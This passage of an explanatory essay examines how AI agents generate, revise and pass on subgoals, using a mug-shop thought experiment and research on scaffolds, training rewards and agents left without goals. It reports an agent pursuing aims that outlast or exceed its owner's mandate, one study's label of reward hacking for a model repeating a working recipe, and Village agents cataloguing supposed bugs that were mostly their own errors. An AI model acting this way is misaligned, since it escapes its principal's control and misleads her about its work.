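| Means | The agent drops it | The agent drops it | The agent switches |
| Specification | The agent drops it | It defines what "achieved" means | The agent uses it to judge the route |
| Added aim | The agent keeps it | The agent keeps it | The agent keeps it |

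The critic is a harder case if he has a point. Suppose he claims that the mugs chip in the dishwasher, and the agent has replied to him fourteen times. The owner tells the agent that a 20-euro test certificate on the product page would reassure buyers better than any reply. If the agent buys the certificate and stops replying, the argument was a means of protecting sales, although a poor one. If it buys the certificate and still posts a fifteenth reply, it was probably not arguing to protect sales.

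A subgoal can also outlast its mandate because of poor record-keeping. If the agent's memory file still contains the line "reply to critic", the agent may keep replying after the owner has cancelled everything else. The owner can delete the line and see whether the agent writes it again. If it does, the aim needs more attention than a stale note, which is easy to fix.

Collecting reviews starts as a means. Suppose the agent learns that further reviews no longer bring in any orders, and it still counts 200 new ones as a good week. It is treating reviews as a specification of growth, but a specification has to be a possible reading of the mandate, and reviews that bring in no orders are not revenue on any reading. The subgoal has become an added aim, even though the agent may sincerely describe it as growth. ("Sincerely" here means only that its plans and reports agree.)

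The tests can also wrongly indicate an added aim when the agent is behaving well. Suppose the agent has promised 60 mugs to a café and delivers them even though the owner has since withdrawn the mandate. It would also have delivered them if revenue had already reached 4,000 euros, or if another buyer had offered more. The promise therefore looks like an added aim on all three tests, but any owner would expect her shop to keep its promises, so it belongs to the implied content of the mandate. A rule in the standing instructions, such as answering every customer within a day, would also look like an added aim, and so might a subgoal that is useful for almost any end, such as keeping some money in reserve. When a subgoal outlasts its mandate, the owner has to find out what else supports it before she calls it an added aim.

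### Choosing a research question

In research, means and specifications can be impossible to separate. Suppose a university gives an agent sleep-tracker data and memory-test scores from 300 students, with the mandate "run this research project on sleep and memory". The agent decides to investigate whether students who sleep longer remember more words the next day.

This looks like a choice of means, since an answer would help people understand sleep and memory. It also specifies the end, because "sleep" now means hours of sleep and "memory" means recalling words. The agent may never have made those decisions separately. It might have chosen hours for the practical reason that the tracker records them accurately, and in doing so settled what the project was about.

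The tests give mixed results. Cancellation doesn't separate means from specifications, because the agent should drop the question in either case if the university cancels the project. The satisfaction test points to a specification, because nobody can tell when the project is finished without knowing what question it had to answer. For the substitution test, suppose a similar question would take an afternoon instead of a month. If the agent switches, the original question looks like a means. But the new question is a faster means only if it serves the same end, and it is unclear from the mandate whether a study of naps would still be the same project.

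The agent may also change its question during the work. Suppose it finds that hours of sleep make almost no difference, while students with regular bedtimes remember noticeably more, so it starts to study bedtimes instead. If the end was to explain why some students remember more than others, the agent has found a better means, but if the end was to measure the effect of sleeping longer, it has replaced the end. The university never chose between these ends, and the agent's first question doesn't show which one it was pursuing, since that question would have been a sensible place to start for either.

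Wiggins's idea of a constituent explains why this happens. Answering a good question about sleep is part of understanding sleep, just as the concert is part of the entertaining evening. So the argument about goal content still applies to the agent's choice of question, but that choice can't be divided into a part that served the end and a part that defined it. The university could keep more of the choice by asking the agent for five questions and picking one, although the agent would still have decided which five to offer.

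## How agents generate and revise subgoals

The model writes an agent's subgoals, such as five research questions to offer a university, but the scaffold determines when to prompt the model for them, what information to give it and what to do with its answer.

### Plans, lists and queues

The simplest scaffolds never prompt for subgoals. In a plan-act-observe loop, the model may state a subgoal in its reasoning, such as "people fill baskets and leave, so I should find out where they give up". The subgoal can be based on whatever the agent has just seen, but it lasts only as long as the model keeps acting on it, and a few interesting emails may displace it.

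Other scaffolds prompt for a plan first. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a planner runs once, before the agent acts, and writes an ordered list of subgoals that state what to achieve rather than how. The model then picks a subgoal to work on at each turn. The planner has only the instruction and at most an initial observation of the environment, so its plan for the shop would mostly reflect the model's general assumptions about shops.

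Plans made this early often turn out to be wrong. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond takes at least 13 subgoals in the right order. When a subgoal fails, the scaffold sends the model a description of the situation. The model explains what was wrong with the plan, for example that the agent needed a stone pickaxe but had only a wooden one, and writes a new plan. A separate network, trained on earlier play, estimates how many steps each available subgoal would take and favours the nearest. If the agent needs wood and acacias are closer than oaks, it cuts down an acacia. The method nearly doubled the overall success rate of earlier planners on 71 tasks. ADaPT, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes, breaks a task down only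 after the agent has failed at it, and repeats this until the pieces are small enough for the agent to complete. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) instead trains a planner to judge how much detail a task needs.

A task queue goes further because the list can grow. After each task, BabyAGI prompted the model to add new tasks based on the result and then reorder the list. Such a queue may never run out, so a two-word instruction from the shop owner could keep the agent working for months. This approach also depends on good records. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built proposes a task at the start of each run, and it may refine or replace a task the user has given it. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. It produced the most varied tasks when it saved the task, the action and the outcome together.

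A subgoal in a plan doesn't necessarily guide what the agent does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans, then ran the models in an ordinary loop that showed them the plan without enforcing it. On simulated household tasks, the agents carried out the whole plan in order in about 22 to 27 per cent of runs. They did so in 37 to 50 per cent of runs when the plan had four or five steps, but in only 5 to 21 per cent when it had six or seven. These figures come from a rough automated check that agreed only modestly with two human annotators, although the annotators agreed no better with each other.

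With the best enforced plan structure, one model's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48 per cent to 92 per cent, though that version could also try several plans and keep the most promising result. Another model's ratings of the plans hardly predicted whether the agent would succeed, with correlations of 0.18 at most. Owners who read an agent's plan to learn its goals should also read the log of its actions.

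### SelfGoal

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SelfGoal*, designed a scaffold that revises subgoals while the agent works, without any further training of the model. It keeps them in a tree, with the main goal at the root and more specific subgoals further out. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a first action. The scaffold shows the model the main goal, the action and the result, and prompts it for subgoals, which become the first branches.
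2. The model looks at the subgoals at the ends of the branches and selects the few that would help most in the current situation.
3. The scaffold adds the selected subgoals to the prompt, and the agent acts.
4. The model breaks the selected subgoals into more specific ones, taking into account what has just happened.
5. The scaffold discards new subgoals that are too similar to existing ones, adds the rest to the tree and returns to step 2.

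To compare subgoals, the scaffold turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It adds a new subgoal g only if

cos(g, h) < ξ for every subgoal h already in the tree,

where cos is a measure of similarity that reaches 1 for identical meanings, and ξ is a threshold. "Ask buyers for reviews" would probably not get past "collect product reviews". The tree stops growing when several rounds in a row add nothing. The scaffold can then prune it by deleting subgoals that the model has not selected for more than five consecutive rounds. Pruning made almost no difference to the scores, probably because the model was already ignoring those branches.

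The tests were four games. In the first, five players privately decide how many tokens to put into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In the second, five players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins, which pushes careful reasoners towards zero. In the third, four bidders with $20,000 each compete for 15 items at auction. In the fourth, two agents divide items that they value differently, and the agent under test tries to keep their profits as equal as possible.

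Yang, Chen and colleagues compared SelfGoal with four alternatives: ReAct (the plain plan-act-observe loop), ADaPT, Reflexion, which has the model write notes on what went wrong, and CLIN, which keeps a list of lessons about what causes what. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Game | ReAct | ADaPT | Reflexion | CLIN | SelfGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens: contribution (lower is better) | 19.55 | 16.70 | 22.90 | 31.35 | 11.95 |
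| Guessing: 100 minus average guess (higher is better) | 92.57 | 91.31 | 94.41 | 90.88 | 94.54 |
| Auction: skill rating (higher is better) | 36.46 | 35.40 | 34.41 | 38.98 | 39.02 |
| Bargaining: profit gap (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.71 |

Across seven models, SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though some of the margins are tiny. When the five methods bid against each other using GPT-4, SelfGoal's rating was 1.8 points above CLIN's, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in either rating.

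GPT-3.5 scored 2.87 rating points higher in the auction and 3.10 higher in bargaining when GPT-4 built the subgoal tree for it. Good subgoals therefore helped even an agent that could not have written them itself. More subgoals did not always help, because with a high threshold the tree filled up with near-repeats and the model kept selecting several versions of the same idea.

The trees also contain subgoals that came from neither the goal nor the game. The prompt for the first subgoals first describes how human behaviour serves survival, with food and shelter as examples, and then asks the model to reason by analogy. In the published tree for the token game, "Establish Communication" appears four times and several subgoals involve forming alliances, although the players only choose a number of tokens in private. The model seems to have brought in general ideas about how groups cooperate.

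All four games have a fixed scoring rule, so nearly everything in these trees is a means to a higher score. With a mandate like "grow revenue", the tree would also need to specify the goal more precisely before the model could select the most useful subgoals.

The models in these tests are several generations old, but later systems still revise subgoals during the task. *ReAcTree* (2025) also grows a tree, and gives each subgoal its own agent. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a checklist instead of a tree for tasks on websites. At every step the agent reviews its history, marks which subgoals it has completed and replans if one is still missing. This raised the success rate of Google's Gemini by about ten percentage points.

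In the same study, 79 per cent of the runs that completed every subgoal also completed the task. Only 60 per cent of the successful runs had completed every subgoal, so the others had found another way. Many subgoals are therefore optional, even when a task has a definite answer.

### Goals that build on what the agent can do

While SelfGoal derives subgoals from a main goal, other systems choose them based on what the agent can already do. The best-known example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023. Its scaffold gives a language model a description of what the agent is carrying and which tasks it has completed or failed, and the model proposes a suitable next task. An agent that can make a wooden pickaxe, for example, might next try to mine stone. The agent writes code to carry out the task, and if the code works, Voyager saves it as a skill for later tasks.

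*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that learns in a simulated kitchen without a list of goals. It starts by acting at random. After each episode, GPT-3.5 describes up to ten things the agent has achieved, such as opening the fridge, and these descriptions become goals to practise. After 4,000 episodes, GPT-3.5 also begins to propose harder goals. Given a description of the last episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, it combines two to four of those goals into a new one. For example, it combined frying a diced apple, slicing a potato and roasting the potato into the goal of serving a meal. GPT-3.5 also judges whether the agent has succeeded. Compared with human judgements, it missed 9 per cent of successes and accepted 9 per cent of failures.

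LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, though many must be paraphrases. Letting the model propose combined goals increased their variety only slightly. Colas and colleagues got a larger and more lasting effect by replacing eleven simple examples in the prompt for describing achievements with more elaborate ones, such as roasting an onion and a pepper and frying carrots. The combined goals were nearly all recipes, because there is little else to do in a kitchen. Much of the system's goal content therefore came from the eleven human-written examples and the kitchen setting.

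A shop agent that worked this way would tend to propose combinations of things it already did well. If it had learned to write emails and edit product pages, it might soon propose a mug of the month with its own newsletter, but it might take much longer to think of cafés.

### Handing subgoals on

Agents now often pass subgoals to other agents. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent divides the work among subagents that run in parallel. The lead agent acts as their principal, so its subgoals become their mandates. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, each subagent's needs include an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. Early versions of the system sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple query.

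When a lead agent delegates a task, the subagent also inherits the lead agent's interpretation of the goal. Suppose the owner of a mug shop asks a lead agent to "grow revenue". The lead agent decides this means recurring revenue and tells a subagent to find ten cafés that would take a monthly delivery. The subagent hasn't seen the owner's request, so it can't know that the lead agent added the monthly requirement. It will probably reject a café that wants to buy 200 mugs once.

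Agents also have to carry subgoals from one session to the next, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The lead agent in the Research system saves its plan to memory for this reason. For long programming projects, Anthropic first used one agent to turn a product description into a task list, and another to build one feature at a time and leave files for the next session. A later version has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, who compares every fresh start to amnesia and credits the improvement to structured feature lists, enforced tests and a record of each change. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, says that a script and one structured text file are enough to build a working version of the basic technique in an evening.

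A scheduled reminder is a subgoal with a time attached. The shop agent might schedule a session every Monday that opens with "check whether subscriptions are growing". Like the agent's note about recurring revenue, the reminder can be mistaken for the owner's instruction unless the scaffold records who wrote it.

Such files can preserve the agent's ideas better than the principal's. When a user told Nachkov and colleagues' agent to favour more novel tasks, it did so in the next run. But it didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared, while the tasks it had recorded for itself kept influencing what it proposed.

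Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it was nearing its context limit, so Anthropic added resets to the scaffold. A subgoal such as "wrap up and summarise" may therefore come from an old scaffold fix that a newer model no longer needs.

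### What training rewards

During training, models also learn habits of setting subgoals. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward often depends only on the final result. In the web tasks that Wang, Gooding and colleagues used, the basic reward is 1 when the agent achieves the goal and 0 at every other step, so it doesn't score the subgoals along the way.

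Suppose a developer trains agents to run online shops and rewards them only for revenue. In one run, the agent spends a week collecting reviews, then repairs the payment page, and revenue rises. Training on that run makes both subgoals more likely. Over many runs, collecting reviews should become less common if it takes time that other runs use better. But if polite requests and constant nagging bring in the same revenue, the reward won't favor polite requests.

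Wang, Gooding and colleagues added rewards for progress. A second network learns to estimate progress Φ on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many subgoals the agent has completed, and the usual formula for a reward of this kind is

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and completing a subgoal raises progress from one third to two thirds, the agent earns an extra third of a point at once. With this training, a small open model, Gemma3-12B, went from completing 6.4 per cent of the tasks to 43.0 per cent. An earlier method without these milestones had already reached 38.4 per cent with a different model, so much of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning in general.

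Rewarding subgoals also changes where they come from. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the subgoals in this experiment, so Gemma learned to make progress as Gemini would define it. *HIPIF* (2026) has the model in training propose its own subgoals. After each step, the model judges whether it has completed the current subgoal and, if so, proposes the next. *TGPO* (2026) trains a model to write subgoals for robots in a form that software can verify. Companies publish little about the rewards used to train their commercial agents, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of an agent's subgoals anyone has checked.

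### A trace from the shop

Suppose the shop owner gives her agent the mandate "grow revenue" in a scaffold much like SelfGoal's. Its developer has added three things to the prompt: every target needs a number and a deadline, there must always be at least one unmet target, and, as an example of a good subgoal, a bookshop asks its buyers for reviews. The agent looks at the order history and the visitor statistics, which show that 200 people filled a basket last month and 80 of them ordered. It writes this tree, with the source of each line in brackets:

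- Grow revenue (mandate)
  - Reach 4,000 euros a month by the end of the quarter (scaffold for having a number and a deadline, model for choosing them)
    - Win back customers who have not ordered for six months (environment for the customers, model for the six months and for pursuing them)
      - Email them a 10 per cent discount code (model)
    - Get more of the people who fill a basket to order (environment)
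    - Collect product reviews (scaffold)

Each label is a guess about what someone would have to change to get a different line. If the prompt hadn't mentioned the bookshop, the reviews might not have appeared. Some other models would probably have included reviews anyway, so the guess could be wrong.

The agent begins with the 120 unfinished baskets and finds that 50 of them belong to customers in the Netherlands. Dutch postcodes contain letters, and the order form accepts only digits. Nobody had expected this, and the agent repairs the form the same afternoon. In the following month 20 Dutch customers place orders averaging 40 euros, while everything else stays the same:

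3,200 + 20 × 40 = 4,000 euros.

The agent has met its target with weeks to spare. The scaffold requires a new one, and the tree becomes:

- Grow revenue (mandate)
  - Met: reach 4,000 euros a month by the end of the quarter (scaffold and model, as before)
    - Done: accept Dutch postcodes (environment)
  - Reach 5,000 euros a month by the end of next quarter (scaffold for needing another target, model for the amount and date)
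    - Become the favourite mug shop of Dutch buyers (environment for the Dutch orders, model for building a plan on them)
      - Translate the product pages into Dutch (model)
      - Advertise in the Netherlands (model)
    - Collect product reviews (scaffold)

The scaffold deleted the branch about lapsed customers because the model had not selected it for more than five rounds. The owner cannot tell from the new tree that the agent ever considered those customers.

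Almost any competent agent would have repaired the form after seeing those baskets, and the repair produced all of the growth. The Dutch plan is much more specific to this agent. Another model might have responded to the same 20 orders by testing the form with addresses from every other country. The 5,000-euro target is easier to overlook because it resembles the first one, but it commits the shop to another quarter of expansion when the owner might have been content with 4,000 euros and a quiet spring.

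## What models choose when no goal is given

The owner's two words and the order history both shaped the mug-shop agent's plan to win over Dutch buyers. Taking the goal out of the instruction removes the first influence. An agent without a mandate has no larger goal for its subgoals to serve, so whatever it pursues must come from the model, the scaffold or its environment. Experiments without a stated goal can't fully separate these sources, because even then the prompt usually tells the agent what tools it has and how it may use them.

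### Calculators and philosophy

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent that uses the Qwen3-4B model and runs in the folder containing its own code. Over several runs in which no user gave it a task, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, and a Celsius–Fahrenheit converter. The rest of its programs were checkers, one each for leap years, palindromes and prime numbers, and several for square and perfect numbers.

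Most of these are beginners' programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute them to how common such exercises are in training data. They report no counts and tested no other model, so their explanation is a plausible guess. The scaffold also made small programs more likely, since the agent acts by writing code and its file tools only read, write and list. The agent tended to repeat tasks it had not recorded, so the string of number checkers may partly result from its poor notes.

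Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave larger models even less to work with. His agents could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who generally only replied. They couldn't run code. Each time the model finished a response, the scaffold restarted it with its full history. Szeider gave each of six models three runs of ten cycles, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

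| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 run started with ant colonies, designed a new search algorithm based on them, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reading the code. A Gemini run predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its memory instead, and recorded the failed prediction as a discovery. An Opus run took up the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank is replaced, and applied it to itself.

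The differences between models are probably real. Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. If the model made no difference, each model would have about a 9 per cent chance of doing this, because all three runs match in 74 (35 + 4 + 35) of the 816 ways to pick three of the 18 runs.

Szeider calls some of the models deterministic in this respect, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that turned to projects 70 per cent of the time would have a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of doing so in all three runs. Szeider also derived the patterns from the same runs he sorted into them, and the boundaries between them are loose. For instance, he counts a Grok run that simulated emotions as a project, while noting its philosophical undertones.

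### Agents that do nothing

Szeider's scaffold did not let agents stop before the tenth cycle. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models an action for ending the run at any time. Each agent worked in a folder of invented records from a public service, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing or a city dividing a budget. The folders contained plenty to do, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. The three open-ended prompts were "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." and an invitation to explore and decide. Each model had 180 runs across these prompts, with up to 50 turns per run.

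The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs. In 80.3 per cent of runs, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same material. Agents produced a document or a task they had set themselves in only 18.7 per cent of runs, compared with 86.0 per cent when the prompt asked for a short summary. The share ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90 per cent for Apertus 8B, although more than half of the Apertus runs produced only boilerplate.

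Some of this inaction comes from the experiment's design. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it, so an agent that mainly responds to events would look idle. Most of the ten models are also small or dated. In a later round, Kozachek and Srivastava told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then worked on at least one pending decision in 87 per cent of its runs, while no other model did so in more than 20 per cent.

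In both experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was told it could do what it wanted. In Szeider's scaffold, it spent ten cycles studying itself. In the other experiment, where it had a folder of public records, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. So the model doesn't always study itself when left alone. It did so in a scaffold that kept restarting it and gave it little to examine except its own notes.

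### Six potions

Free-form choices are hard to compare, because someone has to decide whether a password generator and a prime checker are two goals or one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by offering a fixed set of six goals. They ran each of five models 50 times and compared the results with those of 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

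On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal to brew, then picks two or four ingredients in order, and the flask fills if the recipe is right. A random guess succeeds one time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and one time in 24 for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes share hidden parts, so learning one can help with another. After 12 practice turns with assigned goals, the player has 144 turns of free choice. The player then takes a surprise test on every recipe, including two for potions that were never offered. Human players received no extra pay or credit for learning recipes.

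Molinaro and colleagues measured variety by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a player's free choices that went to potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion, ln 2 = 0.69 for one who divides the turns equally between two, and ln 6 = 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. They also measured how often a player chose the same goal twice in a row, which would happen on 17 per cent of turns by chance. These are the averages, with test results for the six potions on the menu:

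| Player | Entropy | Repeated the last goal (%) | Correct during free choice (%) | Correct in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53 | 70 | 99 |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94 | 68 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93 | 87 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93 | 7 | 16 |

(Centaur is a model that its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments to imitate human choices.)

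People tried nearly everything and usually stayed with a potion for a turn or two. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed it repeatedly. In about half of its runs, it hardly ever chose anything else (median entropy 0.00). Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, although it almost never got the recipe right.

GPT-5's choice is easier to defend than Claude's. The game doesn't define playing well, so each player has to decide what it means. Repeating a recipe that works makes sense if the aim is to fill flasks, but not if it is to learn the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known way to get positive feedback. But the prompt contained no instruction to learn all six recipes, though most people seem to have wanted to learn them without being told to.

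Molinaro and colleagues also conclude that runs of the same model varied little, though their figures support this on only some measures. None of the 150 runs of GPT-5, Claude and Qwen completed a round of all six potions in a steady cycle, while people averaged about two such rounds and differed widely. But success during free choice varied more between runs of GPT-5 than between people (a standard deviation of 27 points against 22), and more still between runs of Qwen. Runs of GPT-5 were alike in settling on particular potions, but the potions differed from run to run.

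Asking the models to reason step by step lowered entropy from 0.12 to 0.04 for GPT-5, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.73 for Qwen and to 1.70 for Gemini, slightly above the human average. Telling GPT-5 and Qwen to act as a student taking part for course credit barely changed their entropy. GPT-5 was just as repetitive when acrobatic moves or invented words replaced the potions.

The models in the main experiment played by text, whereas the people had played on a screen. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4 used a web page like the people's and read the same full instructions. Its entropy was 0.30 and it repeated its last goal 84 per cent of the time, often regardless of whether the recipe had worked. This suggests that the narrowness wasn't caused by the text version and was still present a few releases later. The follow-up is weaker evidence about goals than the main result, though, because a model that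 misreads the screen may fail to notice an empty flask.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have many more options, since they have computers, email and the internet. AI Digest, the research initiative behind the project, normally assigns their goals, but in three separate weeks it let the agents choose their own.

In October 2025, the organisers told the agents, "I encourage you to each choose your own goal to pursue!" (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). They suggested that the agents not all pick the same one, and ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs because the agents had been producing a lot of these. The December goal was "choose your own goal and pursue it!" (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). It had to be something new, and the organisers proposed emptying the email inbox as a side-quest. In February 2026, they urged the agents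 "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would retire that week (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026).

The weekly summaries describe these choices, with a dash where a summary gives none:

| Model | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Archive of AI research papers | Empty inbox | Checker for calendar files |
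| GPT-5.1 | – | Empty inbox | Safety rules for civic projects |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | Checks on a timeline of the Village |
| o3 | Bot that fetches NASA's daily picture | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Data visualisation | – | Village "time capsule" |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Review of online courses, then an AI ethics framework and a history of AI | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer-generated art | Philosophical letters | Website for the time capsule |
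| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Philosophical letters | Article with a human researcher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | – | – | Historical documents for the time capsule |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | Published analyses | Playbooks for community action |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | Kit for clean-up events, then the timeline |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | More than 50 essays on how agents cooperate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | News tool, then a digest made by hand | Catalogue of supposed bugs | Repair of its email login |
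| Gemini 3 Pro | – | Catalogue of supposed bugs | Dashboard of code projects |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | Dashboard of Village activity | Dashboard of contributions |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. The model also took part, and in its summary of the first October day it named itself the star. The summaries are probably reliable about what each agent built, but less reliable about which projects mattered.

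GPT-5 and o3 made practical things in the Village, as they did in Szeider's experiment. All three of Opus 4.1's runs in that experiment were philosophical, but in the Village, where it could browse the web, it compared the prices of online courses. Its successor, Opus 4.5, chose philosophy in December and wrote philosophical letters to people who wrote back.

The organisers' messages explain some of the other choices. In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the organisers' proposed side-quest their main goal. That month's message also left out the October ban on bug reports, and two Gemini agents promptly filled an "Atlas of Friction" with faults that were mostly their own mistakes. One of them dropped the project as soon as an organiser pointed this out. The interest in history in February may have come partly from the retirement notice, which emphasised how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been there.

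The agents also influenced one another. Several joined the time capsule project after one agent proposed it. When Opus 4.6 started its timeline of the Village, others divided the periods among themselves, and the list grew from 276 to 487 events in two days. Because these agents had adopted another agent's goal, their choices aren't separate evidence about what each model prefers. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes a week in which the organisers had the agents elect a leader to choose the group's goal. The agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2, and the group went on to build an interactive fiction game and then a knowledge base.

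### What the set-up contributes

Agents tend to be active when their prompts encourage activity. Nachkov and colleagues encouraged their agent to be curious, and the Village organisers discouraged waiting. Szeider told his agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Kozachek and Srivastava's bare prompts mostly produced idle agents. Their models were weaker on the whole, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone, but the activity in the other experiments is poor evidence that those models would have started anything without being asked.

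A scaffold can supply an agent's goals as well as prompt it to start work. The agent system *GenericAgent* can start when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In the overnight session that *GenericAgent* (2026) describes, nobody gave the agent a task. It chose from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, under a policy that excluded payments and publication. A user who came back to find new tools might credit the model with ideas that the developer had put in the routines.

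An operator can suggest a goal just by answering an agent's question. When one of Szeider's Gemini agents asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

The effect of exact wording is unclear. In one of the public-service folders, Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 53 per cent of its runs when the prompt was "Do what you want." Kozachek and Srivastava found that the share rose to between 80 and 100 per cent with two rewordings that meant the same, but it was also 100 per cent when they repeated the original prompt. These batches had only 10 or 15 runs each, so most of the apparent effect of rewording could be chance or some change in how the model was running.

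Some tendencies carried over between settings. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked ten models by how often each produced anything, once with the public records and once in a nearly empty folder. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings by how often each model read the available files had a correlation of only 0.19, though the nearly empty folder had just two such files. A model's tendency to produce something may therefore be fairly stable, while its use of available material may depend more on what that material is.

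Informal evidence also supports stable tendencies. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) restarted Claude many times on a clean computer with no goal, expecting random choices, and reports that they weren't random. However, the clean computer and the program that runs the agent were also the same each time, so they may explain some of the regularity. Measuring how much comes from Claude would require changing the model and the surroundings separately.

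### How alike the choices are

Agents from different companies might choose much the same goals if their models draw those goals from similar training data. No large study has tested this for goals over long runs, but several have tested it for short open-ended answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 questions with no single right answer. Models repeated themselves, and different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. On a similarity measure much like the one SelfGoal uses to compare subgoals, 81 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.7 out of 1, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

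Two answers can have a high similarity score without expressing the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas scored above 0.8. Answering the same question makes texts similar in topic and form. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained.

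Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, and many other images less often. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Since the models already produced rarer images occasionally, a different prompt could draw out more of them, and the researchers found that prompting did reliably increase variety.

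The original study was criticised for having no human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with human answers in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

A metaphor takes one sentence and a bad one has no consequences, so these figures apply only loosely to a week's work. The agents in the Village were asked not to pick the same goal and could see what others had picked, which would both have increased variety. Even so, two models from different companies built dashboards in the same week of February, and one agent described its own biases in an essay as "text, finite, extending an existing series, legible". Most of the projects in the table would fit that description.

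The gap between 0.857 and 0.750 means that a shop owner who dislikes her agent's plan and runs the same model again will probably get a similar one. She is more likely to get a new idea if she asks a different model, or asks the same one for something it wouldn't normally suggest.

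## Business and charity mandates in practice

Outside the weeks of free choice, AI Digest gives the agents in the AI Village a shared goal, usually in one sentence. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals assigned between April and December of that year. Companies have also put agents in charge of real and simulated shops, with instructions to make money. Each of these mandates states a goal, so an observer can ask whether the agents' subgoals served it.

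### Assigned goals in the AI Village

These are five of the 2025 goals, in the wording of the timeline that AI Digest publishes:

| Mandate | What the agents set out to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
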